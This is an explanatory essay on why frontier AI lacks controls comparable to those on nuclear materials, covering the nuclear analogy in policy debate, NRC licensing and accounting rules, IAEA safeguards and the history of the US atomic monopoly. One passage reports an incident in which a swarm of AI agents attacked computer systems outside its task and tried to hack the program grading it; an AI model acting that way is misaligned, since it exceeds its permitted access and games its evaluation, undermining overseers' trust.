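# Why AI Development Lacks Controls Comparable to Those on Nuclear Materials, and the Argument That It Is in Private Commercial Hands

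## What does it mean to say that AI lacks the controls placed on nuclear materials?

Governments forbid anyone to hold plutonium or enriched uranium without a licence. Holders must account for even small quantities, and in most countries inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts against the material itself. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, developed without a comparable system. Companies build the leading models, and for most of the field's history they did not need permission to train one or sell access to it. Legislators, scholars and heads of AI companies often compare the two cases, usually to criticize society for guarding one dangerous technology while leaving another to the market.

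The criticism combines several claims about law, ownership, motive and cause. Separating them requires some knowledge of how a frontier model is developed and what "nuclear controls" covers.

### Frontier models and their dangers

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A program combines the weights with an input, such as a question or a page of code, to calculate an output. A developer needs chips, data and algorithms to produce the weights. AI chips are processors that do many calculations in parallel, and developers run tens of thousands of them in data centres. The data are text, code, images and recordings. The algorithms determine the model's structure and how it is trained.

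Training starts from random weights. The program compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks and following instructions. Engineers measure training compute, the total work involved, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. The largest runs exceed 10^26 FLOP. Training produces a file of weights that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run, so a thief who took the file would get the model's capability without paying for the training.

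KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as developers that have probably used that much compute. All are companies or parts of companies, as are their main Chinese rivals, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

People compare AI to nuclear materials because it could cause mass death or produce systems that nobody can stop, not because of other harms they attribute to it, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written about both dangers at length. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. In Amodei's view, the cyber risk had already arrived with an Anthropic model named Claude Mythos Preview, and biological risk might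 follow soon.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent loss-of-control incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The behaviour did occur, but Amodei's worry about the same behaviour in a more capable swarm is a forecast, and he sells a competing product.

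### Materials, reactors and weapons

People who say that AI should be under nuclear-style control may have any of three quite different bodies of rules in mind.

Controls on nuclear materials apply to the plutonium or uranium itself, wherever it is moved. They use licences, accounting and inspection to keep it away from thieves and secret weapons programmes.

Controls on power reactors protect people living nearby from accidents. A regulator must approve the design and the site before anyone may build. This is a strict form of control, but it need not amount to a ban. Loris (2026) told a US Senate committee that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had issued a construction permit for the Natrium plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, nine months ahead of schedule.

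Controls on nuclear weapons bind states, and no company can apply for a licence to own a warhead. Governments limit warheads, missiles and tests through treaties with one another. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists many such efforts, from the test ban of 1963 and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 to a 1987 arrangement on missile technology. Controls on weapons overlap with controls on civil materials, since IAEA inspectors count civil uranium to verify a promise about weapons.

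Each nuclear regime suggests a different counterpart in AI. Controls on materials usually suggest tracking chips or model weights. Controls on reactors suggest testing models before release, and controls on weapons suggest an agreement between the United States and China. An argument for one of these measures does not necessarily support the others.

### Who makes the comparison, and for what purpose

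Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, used nuclear arms control as their model. Henry Kissinger helped negotiate the first Soviet-American arms treaties as a US official, and Graham Allison is a Harvard political scientist. They described the 1946 American proposal to place atomic weapons under a United Nations authority, which the Soviet Union rejected, and the treaties the two powers signed once each saw restraint as in its own interest. They concluded that plans requiring great powers to give up sovereignty fail, and counted Elon Musk's 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development among them. They recommended instead a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, a US commission to propose mandatory safeguards, and eventually an international agency comparable to the IAEA.

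Kissinger and Allison thought the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as significant as the similarities. Governments led nuclear development, but companies lead in AI. AI is digital and its deployment is hard to observe, unlike warheads and missiles, which inspectors could count. It also moves too fast for decades of negotiation. They wrote that as private actors weigh risks against rewards, "national interests are certain to be underweighted". They gave no example of a company doing this, and a few paragraphs later they credited the major developers with recognising responsibilities to the country and to humanity.

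Company leaders have used the nuclear comparison for several purposes, and their choice of analogy fits the policy they want. Sam Altman of OpenAI, as Vermeer notes, suggested an international body like the IAEA to oversee AI development. Amodei has used the comparison to defend export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods abroad. Selling advanced AI chips to China, Amodei told an interviewer in January 2026, is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). On domestic rules for AI models, including Anthropic's own, Amodei said the best analogy for the present was cars, airplanes or drugs, and that only later, perhaps soon, might the most powerful systems resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". The two positions are compatible, since one concerns arming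 a rival state and the other concerns public safety.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the comparison. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that computing power, like enriched uranium, has good and bad uses, and that the United States does not send enriched uranium to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said that China can make chips itself. At Stanford, Huang said that a billion people have Nvidia processors and that he recommends them to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

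That answer works against comparing chips to bombs, but much less well against comparing them to uranium, which also has a large and useful civilian trade. Patel's premise was also wrong, because countries do export enriched uranium, as reactor fuel and under conditions. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s set out to spread nuclear materials and know-how for peaceful use. Vermeer judges that the programme probably accelerated proliferation and also produced much of today's system for preventing it. So this history supports supplying uranium under conditions at least as well as it supports refusing to supply it. Both camps have money at stake, since export limits take customers from Nvidia and slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

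Members of Congress have applied the word "nuclear" to different kinds of AI proposals. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reported that the Colorado senator cited existing rules for both nuclear weapons and new aircraft as precedents for AI safeguards, but also wanted American frontier AI to be the best in the world. Weapons treaties and aircraft certification have little in common beyond being strict. A bill backed by Senator Richard Blumenthal is closer to reactor licensing. It would require developers to submit information to an Energy Department programme, possibly including code and model weights, and FedScoop reported that it would keep a system out of use until the developer had shown compliance.

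The ATOMIC Act addresses literal nuclear risks from AI and does not rest on the analogy between AI and nuclear materials. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced it in July 2026 to have the Energy Department's laboratories test advanced AI for risks such as a model generating sensitive nuclear information, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). An aide to Maloy told the Deseret News, whose article KSL republished, that the bill was research and was "not putting guardrails" on AI.

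Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the right precedent for governing it depends on how AI develops. Nuclear-style international governance may fit if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Genetic engineering is the better guide if AI is dangerous but cheap and accessible, and the Internet is the better guide if the risks are minimal. These conditions are empirical, so the dispute over the nuclear analogy can be answered, though the answer can change as the technology does.

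### What scholars have taken from the nuclear case

The academic literature focuses more on what AI governance can learn from nuclear history and governance than on whether AI is "like" a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, then followed up their reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but left out those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

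The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development of a transformative technology.** These studies look at the 1930s and 1940s, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret and the failed American plan for international control.
- **International security and strategy.** One proposal here adapts nuclear deterrence: states would hold back from a bid for dominance through AI because rivals could sabotage the attempt.
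- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the favourite model and also the favourite target, with critics pointing to its weak enforcement and to how much harder software is to monitor than uranium.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Authors study the regulators of nuclear power and aviation, and Hatz finds them fairly optimistic about adapting what those agencies do.

Hatz's central finding is that much of the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology does not depend on the two being alike. She accepts the differences behind the usual objection to the comparison, including AI's intangible software, its rapid progress, the dominance of private industry, and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Writers can still use the vocabulary of nuclear strategy to describe AI rivalry, even where that rivalry works differently, and can draw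 warnings from the failures of nuclear diplomacy. The precedent of the bold 1946 plan makes it possible to discuss equally bold proposals for AI. If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software, finding out why is also useful.

The argument is sound within its limits, but the sample in Hatz's review is biased towards it. A scholar who thought the comparison worthless would seldom write a paper drawing recommendations from nuclear history, and Hatz notes that strong criticism of the IAEA model has appeared in newspapers and magazines. Her review describes how people use the analogy, but it cannot show that the policies they derive from it would work.

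### Four separate claims

The reproach that society guards uranium and leaves AI to the market breaks down into these claims:

1. AI lacks controls of the nuclear type.
2. Frontier AI is in private commercial hands.
3. Commercial motives override concern for civilization in its development.
4. Private ownership is the reason the controls are missing.

The claims about law, ownership and motive are logically independent. The causal claim does require that controls are missing and that AI is privately owned, but both could be true without one causing the other.

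Whether AI lacks these controls depends on statutes and practice, including whether developers need an authority's approval before doing certain things, whether anyone counts chips or inspects laboratories, and what happens to violators. Some controls may exist while others do not. Amodei mentions California and New York laws that require transparency from developers, and US restrictions on chip exports, so AI is not entirely without controls. Controls could also be absent under public ownership, if a government ran its own AI laboratory and let no outsiders in.

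Ownership covers shares, voting rights, funding and who decides when to train or release a model. It implies little about what controls the owner is subject to. For example, private companies run nuclear power stations under licence and also build airliners.

Motive is harder to establish, because what executives and their critics say proves little. The useful evidence is how companies acted when safety and revenue conflicted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argued that companies also copy each other's good practices, partly to attract staff. He maintained that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. Two months earlier, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's first essay on pacing, Karpf (2026) had argued that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" and pointed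 out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Both descriptions can be accurate. Commercial pressure could also prevail in a state-owned firm with sales targets, and a state laboratory with no sales could neglect civilization for national advantage. Kissinger and Allison complained that companies give too little weight to *national* interests, which are not the same as humanity's.

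Testing the causal claim requires comparing cases. Aviation, medicines and nuclear power combine private ownership with strict control, which counts against any simple version of the claim. A record of companies defeating or weakening bills would support it. The test must also rule out other explanations: software is hard to inspect, AI changes faster than legislatures act, governments fear falling behind China, and people disagree about the danger. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) reported that Congress had yet to agree on meaningful safeguards while some of the field's prominent leaders were asking for stronger oversight. Their requests are some evidence against the idea that industry simply refuses to accept rules, although a chief executive can favour regulation in general and still oppose each particular bill.

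## How are nuclear materials controlled?

A nuclear explosive requires plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the rarer uranium-233, all of which are hard to produce. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3% and 5% for ordinary reactor fuel. Regulators call uranium highly enriched when the share is 20% or more. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel during use, and a reprocessing plant has to dissolve the spent fuel to extract it. Governments can therefore hinder bomb-making by monitoring a few materials and the few kinds of plant that produce them.

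These materials are "special nuclear material" under American law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian holders under Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 70 covers licences, Part 73 security, Part 74 accounting and Part 110 exports. The Energy Department runs a separate system for weapons material.

Suppose a company wants to make experimental reactor fuel from 1,600 grams of plutonium and some highly enriched uranium containing 1,000 grams of uranium-235.

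### Permission to hold the material

The NRC controls possession of special nuclear material, such as plutonium, much more strictly than ownership. Part 70, reproduced in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material*, forbids anyone in the United States to receive, possess, use or transfer the material without a licence. NRC's *General license to own special nuclear material* lets anyone own any quantity, but the owner needs a specific licence to take possession of it, move it, import it or export it. The general licence dates from 1968, four years after Congress ended the government's monopoly on ownership.

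eCFR's *Contents of applications* requires an applicant company to name its principal officers, state their citizenship, and report any foreign control it knows of. The company must state what it will do with the material, where and for how long, and give the exact amount, chemical form and isotopic content. For the quantities in this example, it must also submit an accounting programme, a physical security plan and a contingency plan for theft and sabotage.

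The NRC must refuse the licence if it finds that granting it would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or would pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. Under the licence's conditions, the holder may not build an atomic weapon or any component of one, transfer the licence to a new owner without the NRC's written consent, or weaken its accounting programme without prior approval. eCFR's *Authorized use of special nuclear material* adds that the holder must keep to the places and purposes named in the licence.

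The NRC must hold a hearing before it licenses a uranium enrichment plant, and must inspect the finished plant before the operator may start it. These steps take time, but companies do complete them. The NRC licensed the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant, in Kentucky, after a 16-month review that finished two months early (NRC, 2026).

### How much is dangerous

The NRC scales its requirements to the amount and type of nuclear material. Each category below covers amounts from the quantity shown up to the minimum for the next higher category.

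| Category | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-235, at lower enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2,000 g | 5,000 g | None |
| II | Over 500 g | Over 1,000 g | 10,000 g at 10–20% |
| III | Over 15 g | Over 15 g | Over 1,000 g at 10–20%, or 10,000 g below 10% |

Category I is also called a "formula quantity", because the NRC uses a formula to add up mixed holdings:

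grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

Uranium-235 counts here only if it is in highly enriched uranium. The company's holding comes to 1,000 + 2.5 × 1,600 = 5,000, exactly the threshold for Category I. With ten grams less plutonium, the total would be 4,975, and the company would face the lighter rules of Category II. A sharp threshold tempts companies to stay just under it or to split their stock between buildings. To address splitting, Part 70 lets the NRC treat nearby sites under one licensee's control as a single site when it sets security requirements.

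The IAEA uses a larger unit, the "significant quantity," which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* puts the figure at 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. A significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility that someone could make a bomb, and the Center warns against reading it as the minimum needed for one. The American threshold for full protection is a quarter of the IAEA's figure for plutonium and a fifth of its figure for highly enriched uranium. The NRC uses its threshold to determine how heavily a company must guard its stock, while the IAEA uses the significant quantity to determine how large a diversion its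 inspectors aim to detect.

### Guards, vaults and trucks

Part 73 starts from a list of attacks that a licensee must be ready for, including attackers arriving by land or water, an insider, a vehicle bomb, a bomb carried by boat, and a cyberattack, according to eCFR. Another part of eCFR requires the licensee to know the identity, quantity and location of all its material inside the protected area and to detect any unauthorized movement. The vault must be windowless and built to delay a forced entry.

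At Category I sites the guards are armed, and some serve in tactical response teams. Guards must requalify with their assigned weapons every twelve months, by day and by night, and they get one scored attempt per calendar day. If a guard fails, federal regulations in the eCFR require the company to take that person off armed duty until they have retrained.

The material must have the same level of protection during transport. CustomsMobile's *General performance objective and requirements*, a copy of the federal text, extends this duty to anyone who transports, imports or exports a formula quantity. The transport plan must provide for armed escorts or a specially designed truck or trailer, as appropriate.

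The sender and receiver of a shipment both report it to a national database so that officials can compare the two accounts. The sender has until the close of the next working day, and the receiver has ten days. If their measurements differ by too much, the company has to investigate. For a 1,600-gram container of plutonium, that means a difference greater than both 50 grams and twice the standard deviation of the difference.

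### Counting the material

*Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (eCFR, Part 74) requires anyone licensed to hold even one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 to file regular reports. A holder who discovers a theft or attempted theft must tell the NRC within one hour.

eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* requires much more of those who hold a formula quantity, including monitoring the material while they process it. For material that one person could carry out unnoticed, the monitoring must have at least a 95% chance of detecting the sudden loss of a formula quantity within three working days. If the data indicate a loss above that amount, the holder must stop the related processing, with narrow exceptions, and telephone the NRC within 24 hours. The people who keep the accounts must be independent of those responsible for production.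 The system must also be able to catch falsified records, even when an accountant colludes with someone who controls both the guards and the accounts.

Every six months the company measures everything it holds and compares the result with its books:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments and other removals − closing stock

If a plutonium plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 45, it should have 105 left. If it finds only 104.4, then 0.6 kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen those 600 grams, or the plutonium may be stuck inside pipes, may have left in the waste, or may never have existed because the scales were slightly off.

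The NRC uses statistics to distinguish these cases. The company estimates the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap caused by measurement alone. It must investigate any plutonium gap larger than both 200 grams and three standard errors. If the standard error is 150 grams, the limit is 450 grams and the missing 600 grams triggers an investigation. If it is 250 grams, the limit is 750 grams and the same gap does not. Poor measurement would therefore make theft easier to hide, so the NRC also caps the standard error at 0.1% of "active inventory" (roughly the sum of the four quantities in the equation), which would be about 300 grams here.

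Material accounting works well for small stocks but badly for large ones, because measurement error grows with the amount of material while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. A standard error of 1% on 800 kilograms of plutonium is 8 kilograms, a full significant quantity. An alarm set at three standard errors would sound only if the gap between recorded and measured stock reached 24 kilograms. If someone took 8 kilograms, measurement error would have to add another 16 to trigger the alarm, which happens about 2% of the time if errors follow a normal distribution. To catch an 8-kilogram loss 95% of the time, with false alarms in no more than 5% of checks, the plant would need a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.3%.

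Taking stock more often helps only partly. If the plant processed the 800 kilograms over a year and took stock monthly, each month's error would be about 0.67 kilograms. Independent errors would largely cancel, leaving about 2.3 kilograms over the year. But a badly calibrated instrument is off in the same direction every month, so the twelve errors would add up to the original 8 kilograms.

The NRC's rules for formula quantities exempt reprocessing plants, which handle the most plutonium in bulk. This exemption may soon matter more, since the NRC (2026) has proposed a streamlined licensing path for such plants. The tolerances for low-enriched uranium are also looser. At a large fuel factory with an active inventory of 40,000 kilograms of uranium-235, twice the standard error may reach 100 kilograms, more than the IAEA's 75-kilogram unit.

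Companies must report nuclear material by the gram, but nobody can measure the material in a large plant that precisely. The loss of uranium at a factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the 1960s is still disputed. Regulators rely on guards, seals and cameras partly because accounting cannot rule out the theft of small amounts over time.

### Exports, inspections and penalties

To sell its fuel abroad, the company needs a separate licence under Part 110. For a significant shipment of nuclear material, the United States must normally have a cooperation agreement with the receiving country. That country must promise not to use the material in explosives, to protect it physically, and to ask for American consent before passing it on or reprocessing it. A country without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear work, not just the American shipment.

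In the United States, NRC inspectors check that licensees follow their plans. At power plants, they have also staged mock attacks to test the guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that the NRC will stop leading these drills by 2028, and that plant operators will then run them while the NRC observes.

A company that breaks the rules can lose its licence, and the NRC may then take back the material at once. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, the NRC may seize the material before the usual legal proceedings. It can also ask a court for an injunction or a civil penalty. Willful violations are crimes. Under the Atomic Energy Act, possessing special nuclear material without a licence is punishable by up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help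 a foreign state.

### Rules under revision

The current administration wants these controls to cost less. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, including those on reactor security. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published that June, would replace many detailed instructions with general performance standards. The agency estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of it going to industry. In the NRC (2026) announcement, Chairman Ho K. Nieh promised to remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". Another proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, would amend Part 70 but not the accounting rules in Part 74.

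In October, the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that the change lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, while the NRC still judges the safety of each commercial project itself.

Nuclear regulators do consider commercial interests, though companies still need a licence. Under Part 70, the NRC cannot impose a new requirement on an existing fuel facility unless the added protection is substantial and justifies the cost. The NRC may set cost aside when it considers a change necessary for adequate protection, or when the facility is breaking existing rules. Companies therefore cannot use expense to lower this minimum level of safety, though they can and do argue about the cost of anything beyond it.

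### The international system

A national regulator can stop a thief or a careless company, but not its own government if that government wants a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addresses this problem and covers nearly every country. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, the checks that verify the promise. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

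Each non-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state must declare all its nuclear material, keep accounts of it and report any changes. Inspectors compare the reports with plant records, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a form close to weapons use, the IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month.

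The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, extends oversight beyond declared nuclear material. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. Signing is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought a protocol into force.

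The main exporting countries coordinate their export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They formed it in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group lists the materials and equipment that its members should export only under certain conditions. Each government applies these guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws. In 2008 the members agreed to exempt India from the requirement that a buyer place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

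Most of these controls do not apply to the states with nuclear weapons. The five recognized weapon states let the IAEA inspect only selected civilian facilities, under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and their agreements cover only specific facilities and materials. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 about these eight countries refer only to the items under safeguards. Nuclear-armed states hold almost all of the world's highly enriched uranium, so most of the material that could go straight into a bomb is outside international inspection. The NRC regulates American companies, but no outside body audits the American stockpile as a whole.

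### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had signed the treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors were checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct and had little means of testing whether it was complete. Inspectors with much stronger powers from the UN Security Council uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. They later learned that in 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards, hoping to finish before the IAEA noticed.

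The Iraqi case led to most of the modern system. In 1992 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections at undeclared sites, and the agency began to use intelligence from member states and environmental sampling. The Additional Protocol followed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its controls to equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, much of which Iraq had bought openly from Western companies.

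Detection worked in North Korea's case. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA chemists dated samples from the plant and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002, when the deal collapsed. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

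The response to this failure was weaker. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2009 it declared that a state remains responsible for treaty violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to demand the right to take back their exports from a state that withdraws. But the treaty still lets a member leave on three months' notice, and the IAEA can only report a violator to the Security Council, where the five weapon states each have a veto.

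### Six functions to look for in AI

A claim that AI lacks nuclear-style controls should specify which ones are missing. The nuclear system performs six functions, and a weakness in one can make the others ineffective. Iraq exploited weak inspections to hide a weapons program, and North Korea continued its program after being caught. The table lists a corresponding question about AI for each function.

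| Function | Who performs it for nuclear materials | Question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Define the hazard | Lawmakers and regulators name the materials and set amounts | What exactly is dangerous (chips, weights, training runs or abilities), and above what level? |
| Permit | A national regulator, before anyone takes possession | Must a developer wait for an authority's approval, and at which step? |
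| Count | The holder, which reports to the regulator | Does anyone outside the company know how many chips or copies of the weights exist, and where? |
| Guard | The holder, to a standard that the regulator sets | Does the law require protection against thieves, insiders and foreign states? |
| Inspect | The regulator and, in most countries, the IAEA | Can outsiders enter, test and look for what the company has not declared? |
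| Punish | Regulators and courts at home, the Security Council abroad | Can an authority stop the activity, or only fine the company afterwards? |

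## How did nuclear materials pass from state ownership to licensed companies?

American companies can own plutonium and enriched uranium today, and private utilities run most of the country's reactors. From 1946 to 1964, the law barred companies from owning either material. Congress ended the government's monopoly in stages, and at each stage a federal agency already had legal power over whoever received the material. Strict control can therefore coexist with private business. But for about a decade, the agency barely used its power to make companies account for the material they held.

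### The government monopoly

The US Army ran the wartime bomb programme, and companies did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plants and everything they made.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved the nuclear programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC became the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and anyone who already held some lost title to it and received compensation. Only the AEC could own a plant able to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Contractors could run the AEC's plants, subject to frequent inspection. Researchers could borrow material, but never enough for a weapon.

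Companies could still mine uranium, though they needed a licence to transfer the ore. In theory the AEC could also license industrial uses of atomic energy, after sending Congress a report and waiting 90 days. But it could not license a business that produced fissionable material, which ruled out ordinary private power stations because their fuel would have produced plutonium.

The Act also controlled knowledge. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate people before contractors or licensees gave them access. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only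 for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material.

### The plan for international ownership

While Congress debated the domestic monopoly, American officials were designing an international one. In March 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, later the AEC's first chairman, produced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of it.

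The plan called for an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, do all the mining, and own the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Countries and private groups could run safer facilities under licence, such as research reactors and, later, power stations. They would lease "denatured" fuel, which contained other isotopes meant to make it useless in a bomb. This approach was too optimistic about plutonium, since bomb-makers can use almost any isotopic mixture of it.

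Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues chose ownership because they did not trust inspection alone. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine was for. Letting only the Authority mine would make any other mine a violation, since "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". They also thought that an agency doing its own research would attract better scientists than one that only policed other people's. Iraq's secret programme later exploited the weakness they had identified in inspection.

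Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* called for "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities. Baruch also wanted punishments that no country could veto. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately described this clause as "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. The main dispute was over whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only after controls were working, which would have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet proposal would have disarmed the United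 States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

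### Private reactors, public fuel

Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies in 1954, mainly for geopolitical reasons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official NRC history, finds that forecasts of energy demand showed no urgent need for nuclear power. Officials worried more that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned that if the United States lost the "nuclear power race", countries in need of energy would move closer to the Soviet Union.

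The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and run reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the secret technical data. The government kept title to the fuel and leased it to companies. The Atomic Energy Commission could charge for its use and reserved a right to take it back. A reactor owner needed a permit to build and a separate licence to operate. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic present this pairing of commerce with a single federal regulator as a model for AI.

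By August 1955, only five companies or groups had announced plans for a nuclear plant. Some members of Congress wanted the government to build reactors itself, but a bill for six public pilot plants narrowly failed in 1956. The AEC preferred private construction but could not compel utilities to build, so it offered research subsidies and free use of fuel for seven years. It also tried to keep safety rules light. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

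The conflict between promotion and safety became public in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report.

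The commissioners approved construction three to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before operating. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but argued that waiting "might delay a very important program". Murray, who had warned of the race with Moscow, voted against. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Five years later a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

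Companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry but far less than a serious accident might cost. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government coverage and capped liability for an accident at the combined total of $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson had chosen the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check".

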